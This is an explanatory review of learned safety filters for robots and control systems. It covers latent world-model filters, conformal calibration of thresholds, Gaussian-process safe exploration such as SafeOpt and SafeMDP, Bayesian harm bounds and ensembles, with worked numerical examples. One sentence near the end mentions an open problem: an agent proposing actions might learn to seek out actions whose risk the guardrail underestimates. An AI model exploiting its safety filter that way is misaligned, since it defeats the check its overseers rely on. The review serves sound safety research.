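# Epistemic uncertainty and conformal calibration in learned safety filters

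## What a learned safety filter is and what calibration asks of it

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes before it reaches the machine, and replaces any action that it predicts will lead to failure. Control engineers have traditionally derived such filters from equations of motion and a hand-written definition of failure, usually a collision. A learned safety filter gets its model of the motion, its definition of failure, or both from recorded data. It can therefore guard against failures that nobody can write down as a formula, but its predictions can be wrong, especially where data are sparse. Researchers add uncertainty estimates to make the filter more cautious there. A method is calibrated when its stated error rate matches its actual error rate.

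Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, and much of the recent work builds on it. They tested the filter on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill is easy to see on camera, but defining one with a formula would require the position of every sweet inside a soft bag. In a small test of 15 lifts per condition, a neural network trained on risky demonstrations spilled sweets about three-quarters of the time. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four lifts, and three of those spills involved a single sweet.

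### The parts of a filter

The task policy proposes actions to achieve the goal. In the Skittles experiment, this policy was sometimes a person steering the arm by remote control and sometimes a neural network. The same filter served both because it checks the proposed action, not how the policy chose it.

When the filter rejects an action, the backup policy takes over, so a rejection protects the system only if the backup policy can keep it safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, include this condition in their proof by defining a state as recoverable only if the backup policy, starting there, avoids failure and reaches a region that it never leaves. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the safest policy that the learned filter can offer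 as their backup, but do not assume that it is safe on the real system.

Camera images are too large to reason about directly, so latent safety filters rely on a world model. An encoder compresses the current observation into a latent state z, a list of numbers (544 in one simulation by Nakamura and colleagues). A transition model then predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. The filter learns to look ahead using chains of these predictions, which researchers call "imagination", so the robot does not have to fail repeatedly during training. The data still have to contain some failures. For the Skittles task, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random actions, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled.

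The failure classifier l(z) is a small network trained on labelled observations. It returns a positive number for a latent state that looks safe and a negative number for one in which the failure has already happened, when it is too late to prevent it. The safety value function V(z) scores how close the system will come to failure from z under the best available actions. In a simulated task with toppling blocks, the classifier marked only the final observation, at step 28, when the blocks lay flat. The value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

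The value function comes from an equation that control theorists call the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

For every available action a, the world model predicts the next latent state z′, and V(z′) is the value there. The maximum picks the highest of these values, so V describes a system that always takes the safest available action. The minimum then takes the lower of that value and the present margin l(z). V(z) is therefore the worst margin along the best available future, and nothing that happens later can offset it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds rewards up, so good moments can make up for a bad one. A negative V means that the filter predicts failure whatever the system does.

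The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, guarantees that the equation has a single solution, which a learning algorithm can approach by applying the equation repeatedly. If every choice of action leads through margins of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, after which the danger passes, then with γ = 0.98, as Huriot and colleagues use, the values at those three states are about −0.08, −0.09 and −0.1. The classifier labels the first state safe, but failure is already unavoidable there. The discount also draws V towards the present margin, so a more distant failure has less effect on it. Ten steps at a margin of 0.5 before that same −0.1 lift the value just above zero, even though failure is still unavoidable.

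A switching threshold ε turns the value into a decision:

- if V(z′) > ε, execute the action of the task policy;
- otherwise, execute the action of the backup policy.

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts for the proposed action. In theory ε = 0 would be enough, but in practice researchers choose a small positive number, usually by hand, to allow for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the robot, while Huriot and colleagues used 0.1 for a value function that ranged from −7.5 to 27.5. An operator can't tell from any of these numbers how often the filter will let a dangerous action through.

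The choice of threshold can matter a lot. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues also ran SQRL, an older type of filter whose score estimates the risk of breaking a constraint. When they lowered its risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of trials with a violation fell only from 28% to 22%, but the share in which the robot never finished its task rose from 4% to 70%. Calibration is meant to replace this tuning with a threshold that has a stated error rate.

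### The Dubins car

Many papers in this field first test their filters on the Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is its position and heading. In Nakamura and colleagues' version, the car travels at 1 metre per second and has to avoid one circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller chooses to go straight or to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second.

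The car cannot brake, and its tightest turn is a circle of radius 0.8 metres. If it heads straight for the centre of the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision once it is about half a metre from the edge, some ten steps before contact. Throughout that half metre, a correct value function is negative, but the failure classifier does not flag a failure.

The problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, so researchers can check a learned filter against the exact solution. The latent safety filter, trained on camera images and headings from 2,000 random drives, classified 97.6% of states correctly. Its backup policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 starting states where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the car's true position.

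Those drives covered the obstacle well. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a car that has to avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no drive into the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the predicted images showed the car jumping out of the rectangle to a safe place. The situation was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the prediction drifted back to scenes like those in the data.

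The Bellman equation compounds such an error because its maximum selects the action with the highest predicted value. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for even one action, a state from which failure is unavoidable can look safe. The backup policy follows the same values, so it may steer towards the hazard. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) attributes the fragility of these filters more generally to their reliance on the world model's nominal prediction, both in training and at each check during operation, without allowing for error in that prediction.

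Gaps in the data can also cause the opposite error, in which a filter classifies safe states as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on drives without any right turns. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, because the model could not predict that manoeuvre. Whether thin data make a filter too permissive or too cautious depends on whether they lack examples of the hazard or of the escape from it.

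### Kinds of uncertainty, error and change

The jump out of the purple rectangle results from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. A few recorded drives into the rectangle would have reduced it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, and more data would not reduce it. In one test by Huriot and colleagues, the car's speed varies randomly at every step between zero and twice its normal value. With enough drives, a model could learn that range but could not predict the exact speed at the next step.

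The distinction between missing data and randomness matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can fill gaps in the data by collecting more, and until then the filter can keep the system in states the data cover well. Staying in those states does not protect against randomness in the system itself, so the filter has to keep a greater distance from the hazard. A filter that does not distinguish the two will reject well-understood actions merely because their outcomes vary.

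The plain latent safety filter handles neither kind of uncertainty. When its world model returns a distribution over next states, the equation uses the average value, although Nakamura and colleagues note that one could use the worst of several samples instead. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be biased even in situations that its training data cover, so a prediction can be wrong even when a good measure of epistemic uncertainty is low.

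A filter can miss a hazard by accepting an action that leads to failure, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a safe one. Filters with similar overall scores can differ in how often they make each error. On the Dubins car, the image-based filter and the filter with the true position had F1 scores, which combine both errors, of 0.984 and 0.987. But the published shares imply that the image-based filter passed about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the other filter, and flagged about 2.7% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 1%.

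Mootz and colleagues distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. Calibration limits the rate of missed hazards, and the number of false alarms then depends on what the encoder preserves. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, a filter that receives only that state can reject the dangerous action only by rejecting the safe one too.

Conditions can also change after the filter is deployed. If the environment changes, the same action from the same state has a different result. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch on the Dubins car's course that multiplies the car's speed by 1.5 and is absent from the training data. If the policy changes, the physics stay the same but the system visits different states. Huriot and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated car on 2,000 trajectories of an unfiltered task policy.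 Once the filter began to override that policy, the car was likely to reach states that were rare in those trajectories. The filter itself can cause this second kind of change, because it alters the system's behaviour every time it intervenes.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most common way to attach an error rate to a threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method treats the predictor as a black box and needs only labelled data that was not used to train the predictor.

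1. Split the recorded data in two. Train the world model, the failure classifier and the value function on one part, then freeze them.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a prediction fits an observed outcome. To control missed hazards, take the actions in the other part that did lead to failure, and use the value V(z′) that the filter gave them. The higher the value of an action that ended in failure, the worse the mistake.
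3. Compute this score for all n held-out hazards and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerable miss rate α. Compute (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold ε.
5. In operation, reject every action whose predicted value is at or below ε.

With 100 calibration scores and a miss rate of 5%, 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. The filter will miss a new hazard only if its score exceeds 96 of the 100 calibration scores. The scores in this example measure safety. Mootz and colleagues score danger instead, which reverses the order, so their equivalent threshold is the 5th smallest score.

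The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Adding the new hazard's score to the 100 old ones gives 101 scores. If no two are equal and the order in which the cases arrived carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 97th or higher, which has probability 5/101, or 4.95%. If the threshold were the 95th smallest old score, the probability would be 6/101, or 5.94%, which is above the limit. This is why the formula uses n + 1 and not n. In general, the new score stays at or below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise that probability.

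The condition about the order of arrival is called exchangeability, and it holds if reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The argument relies on no other assumption, so it holds even if the data are not normally distributed, the sample is small or the network is inaccurate.

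The number of calibration cases limits how low the target miss rate can be. A 5% target requires at least 19 recorded hazards. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so the only way to guarantee the target is to reject everything. A 1% target requires at least 99 hazards, which is a lot of failures to collect on a real robot.

More often the score is the distance between a predicted outcome and the observed one, and the threshold becomes the radius of a set around each new prediction. Coverage is how often the true value falls inside that set. In the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any score, even a poor one, but that the usefulness of the result depends on the score. If a filter's values were noise unrelated to danger,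 using the 96th smallest score as the threshold would still hold missed hazards to 5%, but the filter would also reject about 95% of the safe actions. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so it does not ensure the same error rate in every situation.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a moving machine. Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would make the car jump from place to place, so 100 frames from a single drive do not count as 100 calibration scores. Seo and colleagues therefore treat each whole trajectory as one data point. This does not help when the new trajectories differ in kind from the old ones, as with the slippery patch. The filter's own interventions can also break exchangeability. Cao and Bansal list this among the limitations of their method, since the calibration data may contain none of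 the recovery actions that the filter causes.

### Four sources of caution

A prior, such as a Gaussian process prior, fixes in advance how quickly the system's behaviour can vary between states, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Model disagreement methods train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and treat a wide spread between their predictions as a sign of danger. Held-out calibration sets the threshold from errors on data not used in training, as with the 96th smallest score. Online correction widens or narrows the safety margin according to the errors observed during operation.

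## Gaussian processes and Bayesian bounds, where the guarantee comes from a prior

Measuring that one action is safe doesn't show that a nearby action is safe, because the unknown function could drop sharply between them. Any method that declares an untried action safe therefore relies on an assumption about the function. Researchers using Gaussian processes state this assumption as a prior and prove a guarantee from it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They call safe exploration hopeless without such an assumption, because one would not know where to start.

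Unlike split conformal prediction, this approach needs no recorded hazards. It can start from a single action known to be safe, and if the assumptions hold, the system will probably never fail.

### The confidence band

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user specifies it with a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, here with unit variance:

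k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. The correlation is 0.88 at a distance of half a length-scale, 0.61 at one length-scale, and 0.01 at three.

Gaussian-process regression updates this distribution with measurements. For measured values y with noise variance σ², the updated mean and variance at any input x are

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

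var(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, the matrix K holds the kernel values among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The measured values y do not appear in the variance, which depends only on where the measurements lie. The variance is small near the data and returns to its starting value far from them, so it expresses epistemic uncertainty. The confidence band is

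mean(x) ± √β · sd(x)

where sd is the square root of the variance and √β is a multiplier that sets how cautious the band is. An input counts as safe if the lower edge of the band lies above the safety limit.

Suppose a safety margin must stay above 0, its Gaussian process prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and one noise-free measurement gives a margin of 1. At an input whose correlation with the measured input is ρ, the posterior mean is ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The lower bound is the mean minus √β standard deviations. With √β = 2, it is ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²), which is at least 0 when ρ² ≥ 0.8. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, this holds within a distance of ℓ√(ln 1.25), or about 0.47 length-scales, of the measured input. For general β, the certified radius is ℓ√(ln(1 + 1/β)).

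The radius is proportional to the length-scale, so an engineer who assumes twice the true length-scale will certify twice the correct radius, or 0.94 times the true length-scale. At that distance, the correct model has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so the safety limit is 0.83 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2. If the function came from the correct prior, it would be unsafe there about 20% of the time, compared with about 2% under the engineer's model. The engineer cannot detect the mistake from the one measurement, because both length-scales fit it perfectly.

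### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best of a finite set of decisions without ever trying one whose value f(x) is below a threshold h. The user supplies a kernel, a set of decisions known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the values of two decisions differ by at most L times the distance between them. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the confidence band at every decision and intersect it with the bands from earlier rounds, so that it can only narrow. Call its lower and upper edges low(x) and up(x).
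2. Update the certified set. A decision x′ enters it if some already certified decision x satisfies low(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders, the certified decisions that could enlarge the set. A decision x is an expander if up(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
4. Find the maximisers, the certified decisions that could still be the best. A decision x is a maximiser if up(x) is at least as high as the highest lower edge in the set.
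5. Among the expanders and maximisers, try the decision with the widest band, and add the result to the data.

If h = 0 and L = 2, a certified decision whose band runs from 0.6 to 1.4 has a lower edge that certifies every decision within a distance of 0.3. If its true value were at the upper edge, it would certify every decision within 0.7, so it is an expander if any uncertified decision lies within that distance. SafeOpt uses the lower edge to determine which decisions it may try, and the upper edge to identify those that could enlarge the certified set.

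Without the expanders, the search can stall. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified decision with the highest upper confidence bound. That rule sometimes skipped low-value decisions near the boundary of the certified set, so the set never grew and the search stopped at a local optimum.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision SafeOpt evaluates is safe and, after a finite number of rounds, its best certified decision is within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The guarantee is limited to reachable decisions because SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap to a better region, however long it runs.

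In its first test, on 100 random functions, SafeOpt very rarely tried a decision below the safety threshold. But those functions were drawn from the same prior that the algorithm used, so the test checks the theory but not the assumption that the prior is correct. SafeOpt also made very few unsafe choices in tests on film ratings and on muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries.

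*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to tuning flight controllers, starting from parameters known to work. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes later versions that handle several safety constraints at once. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that certifies a decision when the lower edge of its own band lies above h, the rule in the worked example. This makes the algorithm less sensitive to L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* goes further by selecting new trials directly from the Gaussian process, without a grid of decisions.

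### Why the band holds for inputs the algorithm chooses

SafeOpt chooses each measurement based on earlier ones, so its data are neither independent nor exchangeable. Its guarantee still holds because the confidence band depends on a property of the function, not on how the data were collected.

That property is the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions k(·, xᵢ) and the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights αᵢ, the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is large for functions that take large values or change quickly relative to the length-scale. A function that equals 1 at two points half a length-scale apart can have a norm as low as 1.03, while one that falls from 1 to −1 over that distance has a norm of at least 4.1.

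When measurements contain no noise, every function f in this space satisfies

|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · sd(x)

at every input x and for every choice of measured points. This is a geometric fact with no probability in it, so it doesn't matter who chose the points or why. The multiplier of 2 in the worked example is valid for every function with a norm of at most 2 that passes through the measurement. It makes no difference whether the function is a random draw from the prior. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that an adversary could even choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

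Noise brings probability back in. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that researchers now use most often in proofs, due to Chowdhury and Gopalan in 2017:

√β at round t = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper bound on the norm ‖f‖, R limits the size of the noise, and γ is the most information that the first t − 1 measurements could provide about the function. The noise in each measurement must average zero given everything before it, including the algorithm's choice of input. Under these conditions, the band contains the function at all inputs and in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A band that was right 95% of the time at each separate input would not be enough, because an algorithm that picks inputs with high or uncertain values would tend to pick those where the band is wrong.

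The guarantee assumes that the function stays the same. If a road becomes slippery, the old measurements describe a different function. The proof still holds if the policy adapts to earlier data, but such adaptation is a serious problem for held-out calibration.

The original SafeOpt proof used a much larger multiplier, √β, where β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ) and B bounds the squared norm. With a unit-variance kernel, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 1%, √β is about 260 after one measurement. That multiplier would shrink the certified radius in the worked example from 0.47 length-scales to about 0.004. Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative bounds considerably slow the algorithm.

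### Return paths and unknown dynamics

SafeOpt can jump from any decision to any other, like an engineer who types in new controller settings. A robot has to travel, and it may pass through unsafe states on the way or get stuck at its destination. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore add two conditions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new state only if

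- the confidence band certifies the state as safe,
- the robot can reach it in one step from the set it already trusts,
- the robot can return from it to that set, in any number of steps, through certified states only.

The third condition serves as a backup policy. The designer does not have to provide a recovery manoeuvre in advance, because SafeMDP admits a state only when it has already found a way back. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with high probability the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach. The proof requires a finite number of states and known, deterministic moves, with only the safety of each state unknown.

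SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using elevation maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and the experiment set the safety limit at 25°. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version with the return condition but without the safety limit drove over the edge of the crater.

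In the rover test, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the multiplier from the proof, so the band extended 1.4 standard deviations each way. They aimed for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. An engineer with only one rover on an unmapped planet cannot tune them this way.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), by the same three researchers, turns the method into an add-on for other learning algorithms. The other algorithm suggests a decision, and the add-on explores only as far as it must to learn whether that decision is safe. This resembles the division between a task policy and a safety filter.

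If the dynamics are unknown, the Gaussian process has to predict the next state. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start from an approximate physical model and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors. They assume a strong form of calibration, in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within the multiplier times the standard deviation of the predicted one, for all states, all actions and any amount of data.

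Their safety test uses a Lyapunov function v, a kind of energy that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from every state with energy at most c lowers the energy, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the goal. The true energy after the next step is uncertain, so the test uses an upper bound:

v(predicted next state) + Lᵥ · √β · sd < v(current state) − grid correction

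Lᵥ limits how fast v can change between states. A computer can check the condition only at grid points, and the correction covers the states between them. Suppose the current energy is 4, the predicted next energy is 3, the uncertainty term is 0.5 and the correction is 0.3. The condition holds, since 3 + 0.5 < 4 − 0.3. If the standard deviation doubled, the left side would be 4.0 and the condition would fail, even with the same prediction.

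The algorithm then selects the policy with the largest region that passes the test, collects data inside that region, updates the model and repeats. It needs an initial policy that works near the goal. In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural network that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. They use Gaussian processes to prove that exploration succeeds, but the safety proof holds for any model that is calibrated in the sense above, so in principle a Bayesian neural network would also work if it were shown to be calibrated.

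Koller and colleagues extended this line of work in 2018 to controllers that plan several steps ahead. Uncertainty about each predicted state feeds into the next prediction, so the set of possible states grows along the plan.

These methods suit small systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues check their condition on a grid of states, and SafeOpt needs a grid of decisions. Fiedler and colleagues describe SafeOpt-type algorithms as impractical beyond about three dimensions, while Nakamura and colleagues used 544-dimensional latent states.

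### The unknown norm

Every proved multiplier contains the bound B on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into a number for B. To their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt or its variants, including one they list by Koller and colleagues, had replaced the proved multiplier with a rule of thumb, often a fixed 2, 3 or 4. Where a single failure is unacceptable, engineers cannot correct a poorly chosen multiplier by trial and error, because the trials are dangerous.

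Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb. They generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10, for which the proved multiplier must exceed 10, and drew 10,000 data sets from each. With a multiplier of 2 and the correct kernel, an average of 27% of the bands failed to contain the whole function. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The table gives the share of runs that never started, the share with at least one unsafe trial, and the final performance relative to the best possible.

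| How the algorithm certifies safety | Never started | Unsafe, all functions | Unsafe, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band with a fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proved band, assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proved band, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proved band, assumed norm 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
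| Lipschitz rule, no band | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

When the assumed norm was correct, the proved band's guarantee held, but nearly a third of the runs could not start. Assuming a larger norm as a precaution made this problem much worse. When the assumed norm was too low, the unsafe rate averaged over all functions was just under the 1% that the proof allows. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst function 13.4% of runs were unsafe.

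A wrong length-scale also led to failures. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed one four times too long, about a tenth of the runs were unsafe. The exact share is unclear, because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but only 943 in 10,000 for the worst function, and the overall share cannot exceed the worst function's. If the assumed length-scale is too long, there may also be no value of B high enough for the norm bound to hold, because a function in the space of one squared-exponential kernel may lie outside the space of another with a longer length-scale.

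One reply is to remove the norm from the safety argument. Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), the last row of the table. After a measurement y at x, it certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise. The Gaussian process still suggests where to measure next but has no part in deciding what is safe, so users can tune the multiplier freely. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain and not merely probable. The approach gives up little in the worked example. A norm of at most 2 implies that the function changes by at most 2 per length-scale, and with that slope the Lipschitz rule certifies 0.5 length-scales, slightly more than the band's 0.47. Since the certified set is a collection of balls around measured points, a related version works without a grid in moderately high dimensions.

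LoSBO still requires the user to know the function's maximum slope, L. The main argument for the method is that engineers may find this slope easier to judge than an RKHS norm. In the experiments, however, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They also reject estimating L during operation, because the measurements for the estimate would already have to be safe. The perfect safety record in the table therefore confirms what the proof had already established, that the rule is safe when L is correct. The experiment's new finding is that the rule explores well.

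A second reply is to estimate the norm from data, and *PACSBO* (2024) proposes an algorithm that does this without needing a bound in advance. But data alone give only a lower limit on the norm. In the worked example, one measurement of 1 proves that the norm is at least 1, and it could still be any larger value, since the function could have a deep, narrow dip where nobody has measured. An upper limit requires an assumption about how the unmeasured part of the function resembles the measured part.

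*PACSBO* and the work that followed have not settled the matter. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the objection and concludes that algorithms whose safety relies on a norm bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice. Two months later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presented an algorithm that deliberately over-estimates the norm from data, with a safety proof that covers the whole algorithm, not just the estimate. This result is stronger than those for earlier estimates, but it replaces the original assumption with another one.

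### Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

A Gaussian process prior covers functions that vary smoothly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning to any theory of how the world works. Its long-term aim is to build guardrails for AI systems. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. By Bayes' rule, each theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the observed data. The filter rejects an action if a cautious estimate of the harm probability exceeds a threshold.

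The obvious estimate of the harm probability, a weighted average over theories, can lead a filter to accept a dangerous action. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and give harm probabilities of 1%, 50% and 90%. The average is 6.7%, so a filter with a threshold of 10% accepts the action. If the second theory is true, the filter has accepted an action with a 50% chance of harm.

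For independent observations from a fixed distribution (the i.i.d. case), Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. The products here are 0.009, 0.04 and 0.018, so the filter uses the second theory's harm probability of 50% and rejects the action. They prove that after enough observations this estimate is never below the true harm probability, because the weight of the true theory approaches 1 and the weights of all others approach 0. The proof does not specify how many observations are enough. If the third theory is true, 50% is still too low, and the filter needs more data before the guarantee holds.

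An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its earlier actions affect what it sees later. In this non-i.i.d. case, the true theory's posterior weight may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. The inverse of the posterior weight does not grow on average from one observation to the next, and a positive quantity with that property ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

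Bengio and colleagues use this to build a shortlist of theories. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The harm estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list gives. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps the first two theories and gives 50%, while α = 0.01 keeps all three and gives 90%. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at all times and the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. As with the Gaussian-process band, δ bounds the probability of any failure during the entire run.

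They tested the filters on an "exploding bandit", a simulated game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determines which features raise the reward. The agent earns more by finding better actions, but a reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The prior gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible patterns.

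The results over 10,000 episodes depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the filter rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Explosions were rare when α was near 0, but the filter rejected almost every action and the agent earned little reward. At values in between, the filter did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a failure probability of 5%, the proof requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The filter rejects almost every action when α is that small, and the guarantee doesn't cover the larger values that let the agent do its task.

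Bengio and colleagues also counted how often the estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. At large values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. But the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Even a perfect estimate needs a sensible threshold. A filter given the true pattern still allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

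The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero, and the user must choose α without knowing that weight. Choosing the norm poses much the same difficulty, because a safe choice depends on how well the prior fits the unknown truth. If the prior leaves out the true theory, the posterior in the i.i.d. case settles on the theories whose predictions are closest overall to those of the true theory. These theories can still be wrong about a rare harm that barely affects the fit.

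The computation is also difficult because real theories are too many and too large to list. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect to train neural networks to approximate the posterior weights and to search for cautious theories, but their proofs do not cover the networks' errors. They note as an open problem that an agent proposing actions might learn to find those whose risk the estimator underestimates.

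## Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, where disagreement counts as danger

Gaussian-process methods work poorly beyond a few dimensions, and the latent states that Seo and colleagues use for a robot arm have 1,536. The arm receives camera images, and whether a tower of blocks stays up depends on friction and contact forces that nobody has specified. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) that raw camera input calls for deep neural networks. But an ordinary network returns a prediction for any input, however unfamiliar, without indicating whether the training data support it.

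Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can be a sign that they had little training data near an input. Where data are plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards the same output. Where there are no data, each network's output depends on its random starting weights, so the outputs tend to spread apart. They may not, however, and the networks can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Getting several predictions from one data set

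Kahn and colleagues explain that the variance a network outputs along with its prediction can't replace an ensemble, because it measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Training adjusts the variance only at the training inputs, where it comes to match the noise in the data. Nothing makes it large at unfamiliar inputs.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Bootstrapping adds variety by training each network on its own data set, which is the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with replacement. If the original set is large, each new set leaves out about 37% of the original examples. A rare situation will be missing from some sets, and the networks trained without it may predict something different from the rest.

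Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble because it needs only one network. On every training pass, dropout switches off each unit of the network with a fixed probability. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the outputs over many passes on the same input is the uncertainty estimate. Kahn and colleagues write that dropout underestimates uncertainty and that an ensemble small enough for a robot to run in real time often gives inaccurate estimates, so they combined the two methods.

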